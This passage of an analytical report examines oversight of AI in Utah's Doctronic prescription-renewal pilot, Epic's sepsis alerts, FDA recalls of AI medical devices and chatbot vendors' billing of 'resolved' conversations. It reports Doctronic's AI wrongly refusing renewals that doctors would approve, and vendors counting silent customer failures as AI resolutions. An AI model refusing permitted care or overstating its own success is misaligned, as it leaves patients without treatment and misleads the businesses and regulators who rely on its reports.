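Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in light of the overly cautious decisions. Reversing all of those decisions would have raised the AI's renewal recommendations from 72 to about 81 per 100 requests, an increase of 12%. With a looser setting, the AI would probably also approve some of the 19 requests per 100 where the doctor agreed with its decision not to recommend renewal.

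The lost fees are small, about $35 for every 100 requests at $4 per request. The doctor's time each escalation takes up matters more to a company whose plan depends on doctors handling fewer cases. Doctronic might recover some of the cost if escalated patients paid for a video visit, but the agreement doesn't say whether they do.

Excessive caution can also harm patients. Someone who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a blood-pressure drug, and doctors are scarce in much of rural Utah. Oskowitz said the tuning was meant to improve access. The state agreed that less caution would eventually help patients, but wrote that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Oskowitz's remark shows that Doctronic noticed an error that blocks sales and had a remedy in mind, but not that the company would accept more danger for more revenue.

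Wrong refusals are also easier to notice than wrong approvals. When the AI wrongly refuses a renewal, the patient knows at once and a doctor reviews the case, as with any other escalation. When the AI wrongly approves one, the patient gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. In the first phase, a doctor can catch the mistake before the pharmacy fills the prescription. By the third phase, at least 90% of renewals will have no routine review, while escalated patients will still reach a doctor. The company will then keep learning about wrong refusals but will learn much less about wrong approvals.

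Paying customers could partly correct this. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says repeat use is "off the charts", and the chatbot asks about new side effects at every renewal. A patient who returns after 30 days may report a problem that a doctor's review on the first day could not have caught. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the company must tell users how to complain to the state. But patients badly harmed by a renewal are less likely to come back for another, so repeat customers will tend to report milder problems.

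### What 250 patients can show

About three months into the pilot, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed and rated the risk as none, minor or "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

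If none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 3/250, or 1 in 83 patients. But the AI recommends renewal for only about 72% of requests, so with one request per patient, there would be 180 recommended renewals and the limit would be 1 in 60. Reviewing another 1,000 patients without finding serious harm would lower the limit to about 1 in 300. At 30,000 renewals a year, a limit of 1 in 60 corresponds to at most 500 seriously harmful renewals, and a limit of 1 in 300 to at most 100.

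Even these limits apply to the AI and a doctor working together, because a doctor checked every renewal before it went out. A first phase without harm would be weak evidence of how often patients are harmed when the AI's decisions reach the pharmacy unchecked. That first happens in the second phase, so the count of cases without harm has to restart then.

The sample is even thinner for individual drugs, since 250 patients spread across 192 drugs average 1.3 per drug. Common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol probably account for many of the requests, so some of the riskier drugs may have had no patients at all. Ending the review for all drugs at once, after a fixed number of patients, means that a good record on allergy tablets counts as evidence about blood thinners.

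### The medical board's demand for suspension

Doctronic promised in its proposal to share the benchmark results with the state medical board. The board's chair, Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues first heard of the programme from news reports in January, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension.

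In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because a doctor may need to change a dose, check for a new interaction or decide that the drug no longer works. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to have medical professionals review proposals like the pilot first. The letter gives no evidence that the state had financial motivations.

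The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and a doctor still approved every refill. They denied that the state had any stake in a company's finances, and complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Their denial doesn't address Doctronic's motives, which matter more than the state's because the company supplies the monthly reports.

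The state had the better argument on whether to suspend the pilot in April, because a doctor was approving each renewal and stopping would have removed little immediate danger. The board had a stronger case against letting the pilot move to its second phase on unspecified benchmarks. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, saw flaws in how Doctronic collected data and worried that profit motives were outweighing other concerns. He wanted the state to suspend the programme and redesign it, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

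Other outsiders had red-teamed Doctronic's public chatbot, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found weaknesses. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the flaws persisted after the testers alerted the company. The Utah system has some separate safeguards. The state concluded that these made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops kept the AI from dispensing controlled substances. These conclusions address the worst fear about the pilot but don't explain why Doctronic left known flaws in its public product.

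The state did change the pilot after refusing to suspend it. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It proposed:

- removing flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs from the list;
- asking patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots about signs of bleeding before every refill, and requiring a doctor's visit after about 90 days;
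- barring the AI from renewing short courses of steroids, and requiring regular doctor's visits for long-term prednisone;
- requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

The memo also criticized Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient paying $4 a month, six months of fees would have been $24, so the cap would have been $200. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for claims about renewals.

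Doctronic would not have to obtain a patient's medical records. It would have to recommend sharing them or offer a free video visit, but a patient could decline both. The Office argued that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also noted that pharmacists in Utah can already give a 30-day emergency refill without records or a doctor's approval.

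The Office's other argument, that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, was weaker because the same memo required laboratory results for several drugs still on the list. Doctronic's doctors had also objected to missing information of this kind in 9% of the AI's renewals.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the board, lists the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and stronger requirements for records. These changes were a response to outside criticism and did not depend on an injured patient coming forward. It is less clear whether Doctronic's monthly reports would have led to them, since the reports focus on how often its doctors agree with its AI.

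### Better evidence about disagreement

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warned that nobody planned to evaluate the pilot independently or publish Doctronic's own findings. The state published the five-month results in May and has since begun a third-party evaluation. It also set up a working group with the medical board. The state's list of healthcare AI advisers includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar who had criticised the contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries.

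The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy goes further in its later guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, which it uses to tell companies in healthcare pilots to expect to publish a quarterly report. The report should give the date of each phase change and the benchmark results that triggered it. It should also compare how often doctors disagree with the AI to a measured rate at which doctors disagree with one another.

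That comparison would help because it would replace the two-doctor formula with a proper baseline. According to the state's slides, reviewers already agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. The earlier calculation is consistent with this. If second doctors are as strict as first doctors, the two would disagree on 12% of recommended renewals, while the first doctor disagreed with the AI on 9%.

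But the comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, because the AI's answer is always yes within the group of renewals it recommended. Two doctors who each approve 91% of those renewals, and who object to partly different cases, will disagree with each other more often than either would disagree with a system that approves everything. A fair baseline would have two doctors judge a random sample of all requests, including those the AI escalated, without seeing its answers. The report should then show wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals, since a single agreement rate doesn't show which kind is growing.

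### Nolla's acne prescriptions and the pilots since

Utah approved another pilot in March 2026, giving a waiver to Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In October it added three more, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The state brought in outside evaluators at the same time, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

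Nolla Health's acne pilot lets an AI write a patient's first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review that resemble Doctronic's but end sooner. The last two rows of the table apply the rule of three to a run of patients without serious harm.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI issues | Renewals, from a list that began with 192 drugs | New prescriptions, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin |
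| Reported price | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |
| Doctor approves first | Patients 1–250 | Patients 1–100 |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Patients 251–1,250 | Patients 101–500 |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Upper limit on risk when prior approval ends | 1 in 83 | 1 in 33 |
| Upper limit on risk when full review ends | 1 in 417 | 1 in 167 |

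Nolla's smaller samples could miss a higher rate of harm, but a bad reaction to an acne cream is usually less serious than a bleed caused by a blood thinner. Nolla's AI has the harder task, because it must judge whether the patient has acne, while Doctronic's starts from a clinician's earlier decision. A sample size that is adequate for one kind of drug could be far too small for another, so the state would do better to base each threshold on the worst plausible harm.

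Nolla's monthly fee also creates a different incentive from Doctronic's earnings on each renewal, because Nolla can keep collecting the fee after a refusal until the customer cancels. Subscribers who keep paying have a continuing reason to tell the company about a rash that gets worse, but those who cancel may never mention it.

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the January announcement, although in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the medical board to press for continued oversight by doctors. In early October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's active pilots. The agreement's original 12 months ended on 24 October. It allowed one extension of up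 to a year, but it is unclear whether the state granted it.

On 24 November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Doctronic's first phase meets that definition, but its second does not, because a doctor looks at each case only after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy.

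## Hospital sepsis alerts and recalls of AI medical devices

When hospital software fails to raise an alert, staff have nothing to check, unlike a doctor reviewing a prescription renewal that an AI recommends, as in Utah's pilot. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Many hospitals use software to warn staff of it early. The best-known program comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers reported that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

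### How Epic's model scored patients and spread

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It was a logistic regression, a formula that weights each item in a patient's record, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a probability. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raised an alert when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

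Epic's sepsis prediction model came with its records system, so hospitals already using that system could switch the model on without looking for a new supplier. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records system, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

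Epic says it doesn't charge for the sepsis model, so hospitals' use of it was not strictly a paid pilot. The model presumably helped Epic commercially by making its records system more attractive. Each hospital was the operator, since it set the alert threshold, decided who saw the alerts and could turn them off.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, a Michigan team compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. The study's figures give these counts:

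| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and clinicians were already treating many of those patients. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to review 38 stays with alerts to find one such patient.

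Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise, the University of Michigan reported.

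A later study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how the model's accuracy varied with when it made its predictions. Accuracy was 87% with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% with predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with predictions made before a blood culture was ordered, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection, so the model did little better than guessing before they suspected one. One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as an input, so part of its score reflected what doctors already believed.

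Epic responded to the 2021 study that the analysis had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a team that wanted to flag as many possible cases as it could. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

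Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could look up accuracy figures on its website. That is a fair point, and it means any of the 170 customers could have run Michigan's test. Yet the Michigan researchers described theirs as the first independent validation, about three years after the model's release.

At other hospitals, AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that the sepsis model's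 average AUC was 0.65 in a meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its older models.

However, an independent study at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without increasing harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. This is consistent with the Michigan findings, because even an inaccurate alert can help if it makes staff look at sick patients sooner.

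### Payments to hospitals that adopted the tools

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017 and also rewarded other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary. The programme required hospitals to use a model for predicting sepsis early, but they could use another vendor's or build their own.

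In the reply Becker's reports, Epic does not deny the payments, and the two accounts are compatible. A hospital could qualify without Epic's model, but the free one already in its records system was the easiest choice. Epic was still running the honor roll in August 2026, according to *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The usual argument that paying customers expose failures assumes they lose money when a product works badly. A hospital in the honor roll might instead lose money by switching the product off, which would give it a reason to put up with false alarms. No published evidence shows a hospital putting up with false alarms for this reason. Employees of several large health systems complained to STAT about the sepsis model, and the Michigan researchers tested the model at a hospital that used it.

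### The second version

Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. So the paper can't have prompted Epic to start, though it may have influenced the final model. Epic said only that it was improving the software for its customers, so it is unclear whether customer complaints contributed.

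The new version, which Epic released in 2022, combines many small decision trees and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could assess.

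| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model did better at every site than the first version, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The new model's alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising the sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

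The last row of the table makes the result less impressive. The model's predictions are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. False alarms also remained common, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

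Epic's new version fixed much of the problem, but three years later, in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Ninety-five organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version.

### Why a missed alert may leave no record

When nearly nine out of ten alerts are false, a doctor who ignores one is usually right, and nobody has much reason to record the decision. If ignoring the alert turns out to be wrong, the obvious explanation is that the doctor made a mistake. STAT reported that Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

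A missing alert is even harder to notice. To find one, the hospital has to compare past scores with diagnoses, as the Michigan team did. The result depends on the definition of sepsis and its time of onset. An alert that arrives an hour after the doctor orders antibiotics counts as a success under Epic's original method but as useless under Michigan's.

The harm that follows a missed alert also has other possible causes. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in the 2026 validation died in hospital. If one of those who died received no alert, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and it may be impossible to tell whether an alert would have saved the patient.

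The AI Incident Database lists the failure of Epic's first model, with the Fierce Healthcare story among its reports. It records the failure as one incident, although the Michigan study alone counted 1,709 missed cases. The entry is based on news coverage of a research paper, not on reports from the hospitals where the alerts failed.

### Which software counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of failures in medical devices, but Congress has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for the exclusion:

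- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the reasons for its recommendation.

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The research-training provider CITI Program reads the guidance as treating sepsis alerts as devices. But the guidance isn't binding, and by the time it came out, hospitals had been using Epic's model for years. The first AI sepsis software the FDA authorised came from another company. In 2026 the agency also cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins.

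Federal rules require a device's manufacturer to tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The rules therefore cover some near misses, unlike the federal reporting order for robotaxis. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they need not report malfunctions. If a nurse notices that software has misread a patient's record and corrects the error in time, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

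The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers of many devices may send the FDA grouped summaries of some malfunctions instead of a report on each one. They had this option for 552 of the 903 AI devices that Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report problems with devices (FDA, 2026).

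### What the public reports reveal about AI

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The others may describe a broken cable, or an AI fault that the person reporting it didn't recognise. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, contain redactions to protect trade secrets and sometimes duplicate one another, and that they aren't enough on their own to assign blame.

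At least 16 of the reports were about Medtronic heart monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or to how the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic had the data needed to distinguish an AI error from a display error, so outsiders have to rely on its account for much of this.

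TruDi is a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in roughly three years on the market, and at least 100 after Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. The public record does not include the number of operations, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the AI and how much from wider use or more diligent reporting. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

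Many devices that companies later had to correct were also missing from the public reports. Ren and colleagues searched for the 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, where researchers would look for warnings. They found no reports for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that were eventually recalled. They matched records by company and device name, so they may have overlooked some reports.

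### The 2025 study of recalls

A recall doesn't necessarily remove a medical device from use. As with Waymo's cars, it can mean a software update.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process doesn't require prospective testing on people.

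The study found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of the devices studied. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 44 involved delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Still, the study estimated that 96.6% of devices went through their first year without a recall.

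The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). The analysis accounted for both factors together, along with medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

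Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors might be pressing these companies to launch products faster, but had no data on investors' demands or companies' launch decisions and called for more research.

### The 2026 study and where the two agree

Ren and colleagues started from the 903 devices that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) had catalogued in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They counted 43 recalled devices by the end of August 2024, and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. Both studies found that recalls were uncommon but often came early. However, they drew on the same FDA list, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one.

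They also agree on the direction of the link with clinical evidence, but not on its strength.

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None carried out | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Before any adjustment, devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be recalled as the others, which is close to the 2025 result. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 other variables, devices lacking information about clinical studies had only a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time. The 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none.

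Hardware made a bigger difference to recall rates, which were 12.1% for devices that combined software with physical equipment and 2.1% for software alone. The 2025 study did not adjust for this, so some of the apparent effect of poor validation may be due to the kinds of device that companies test less.

The 2026 model may also understate the value of testing because it adjusts for safety notices and reported problems and shrinks weak associations towards zero. If a fault in an untested device leads to a safety notice and then a recall, adjusting for the notice removes part of the effect of skipping the test. On balance, both studies support more clinical testing, but they don't establish how many recalls it would prevent.

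The 2026 study has nothing to add about publicly traded companies, because it did not include ownership among its variables.

### Early launches or better detection

The 92% figure exaggerates the difference between public and private companies. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately, so one fault in software shared by several products could count as several recalls. Per device, public companies had about ten times as many recalls as private ones. The estimate of 5.9 is a better guide because it is based only on whether a device was ever recalled.

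Sales could account for much of what remains. Suppose two AI devices each make a dangerous error once in every 10,000 uses, and users report one error in ten. A large company's device is used 200,000 times a year and a small company's 2,000 times. On average, the large company would receive two reports a year and the small company one every 50 years. The chance of at least one report in the first year would be 86% for the large company and 2% for the small one, although the devices are equally safe. The 2025 study did not adjust for how many units each company had sold or how often customers used them.

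Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints and more lawyers urging a recall. Ren and colleagues found that devices with published safety notices from their manufacturers, but no reports in MAUDE, had about four times the risk of recall. These devices may have been worse, or companies willing to publish a warning may also be willing to announce a recall.

Investor pressure is also a poor explanation for a difference between public and private companies, because private start-ups have investors too. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue that start-ups' valuations depend far more on FDA clearance than on evidence that patients benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of such evidence. If investor pressure leads to faulty products, private companies should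 have plenty of them, and their low recall rate would mean that many faults remain undiscovered.

Some evidence suggests that public companies launched devices too early. Among recalled devices, 97% of those from smaller public companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 40% of those from private ones. The high share of recalls in the first year is also consistent with rushed launches. But the private companies' figure is based on few recalls, and heavy early use would also reveal faults quickly.

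In one TruDi lawsuit, a patient claims that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the device "as a marketing tool", and that the company lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Internal documents supporting the patient's claims would be much better evidence of commercial motive than a correlation across 950 devices, but a court order keeps the supporting material confidential, so Reuters could not check it.

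A lack of recalls can be weak evidence that a model works. The first sepsis model from Epic, a private company, missed most of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Both studies left it out because the FDA had never authorised it as a device, so it added no recalls to their data.

Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing recalls per use and the time between first complaint and recall. If public companies have more faults per use, early launches are the more likely explanation. If their fault rates are similar but they act on complaints sooner, the extra recalls suggest better monitoring. Companies hold most of the figures on use and complaints, and the public recall data don't include them.

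## Chatbots judged by resolved conversations and user approval

Several large vendors of AI agents charge companies by the resolved conversation, so they need a rule for whether to count a chat as a success when the user leaves without another word. The company may have nothing to compare such a chat with, whereas a hospital can compare its sepsis alerts with later diagnoses.

The operator, the business that puts the agent on its website, pays the vendor, but the vendor defines success. The customer who asks for help pays the operator and doesn't see the vendor's invoice.

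### What each vendor bills as a resolution

Fin, one of the best-known agents, costs $0.99 per resolution. Salesforce has owned its maker, formerly called Intercom, since September 2026 (Salesforce, 2026). Fin counts a resolution when a customer confirms that an answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Not replying for 24 hours after an answer counts as leaving. A business therefore pays when a customer gives up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

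Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent dealt with the request. Under rules it introduced on 18 May 2026, Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified" resolutions. Conversations that fail are called "contained" resolutions and are free.

Salesforce advertises that a business pays nothing for its own Help Agent if a customer "walks away unhappy". But in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje told Martin that the company bills $2 if the two sides exchange at least two turns of messages and the customer then says nothing until the session times out. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said the company had "no visibility" into why people leave. So the promise covers only customers who complain or ask for a person.

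| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence that ends the wait | 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by voice |
| Check on a silent customer's conversation | Detection of frustration during the chat | A language model's verdict on the text | Last feedback must not be negative |
| If the customer comes back | Charge reversed if they return to the same conversation | No charge if they follow up within 72 hours | No reversal in the rules Raje gave |
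| Price | $0.99 | Depends on how the business buys resolutions | $2 |

These rules have changed over time. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Either Fin's original rule was stricter than today's, or Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, simplified the rule in its description.

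Zendesk has tightened its rules for counting resolutions, and at least one paying business had reported a problem with the earlier ones. Under the 2024 rules, Zendesk could count an automatic email as a resolution if the customer clicked on a suggested article and nobody, including the business's staff, replied publicly for 72 hours. In the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, opened by Zendesk's Shawna James (2024), a business described a ticket that arrived early on a Thursday during a busy period. Staff answered it on Monday morning, more than 72 hours later, so Zendesk credited the AI with solving it. The business tested the feature on about 100 real tickets and found that the AI had not resolved about 30% of those credited to it.

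A Zendesk employee replied that more than 90% of tickets are resolved within 72 hours and promised to study the effect of adding a language-model check. It is unclear whether this complaint led to the later changes.

### Silence in 1,000 conversations

Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent answers 1,000 customers in a month. Of these, 250 ask for a person, 250 confirm that the answer helped, and 500 leave without replying. Of the 500 who don't reply, 350 got what they needed. Of the other 150, 30 return to the same chat the next day, 60 phone or email the shop, and 60 give up. The agent has helped 600 people, or 60%.

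These numbers are invented, but the share of silent customers is realistic. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović reported on 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a smaller competitor of Fin and Zendesk. The agent closed 45.9% without human help and passed 5.7% to a person. The other 48.4% ended with neither outcome, mostly because the customer left.

The table applies each vendor's rules to the furniture shop, assuming that Zendesk's language model passes every conversation in which the customer confirmed success, 90% of the silent successes and half of the silent failures.

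| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations billed as resolved | 720 | 625 | 750 |
| Silent failures among them | 120 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of billed conversations that failed | 16.7% | 9.6% | 20% |
| Cost of those failures | $118.80 | Depends on the contract | $300 |
| Resolution rate by the vendor's definition | 72% | 72% | 75% |

Zendesk's rate is higher than its bill would suggest because, since May 2026, the rate has included contained resolutions, which Zendesk doesn't charge for. Before then, the same conversations would have produced a rate of 62.5%, close to the true 60%. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warned businesses that the change might raise their rates. The dashboard still shows charged and uncharged resolutions separately, so a manager can calculate the stricter rate.

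The results depend most on how many silent customers were unhappy. If one in ten had failed to get help, and the same fraction of them returned to the chat, silent failures would make up about 5% of Fin's billed conversations. If half had failed, they would make up 29%.

There is very little public evidence of where real businesses fall in that range. One participant in evidueMaker's (2026) forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, had audited Fin at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month. Typically only a handful were counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. The participant blamed most of those on customers who hadn't followed Fin's instructions or didn't like a correct answer. That may be fair, but instructions that many customers can't follow are also a kind of failure, and an auditor who blames the customer won't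 count it.

Some failures are recorded as successes even though the business saw them happen. A company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums described this in a forum thread started by bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. When equipment breaks, its operators face a queue of impatient visitors. The company's staff sometimes saw the chatbot, Fin, give operators useless instructions, and stepped in before the operators asked for a person. Fin then counted the conversation as its own resolution, and the company had to pay for it. During a server outage, the company paid about $1 for each customer its own staff told about the fault.

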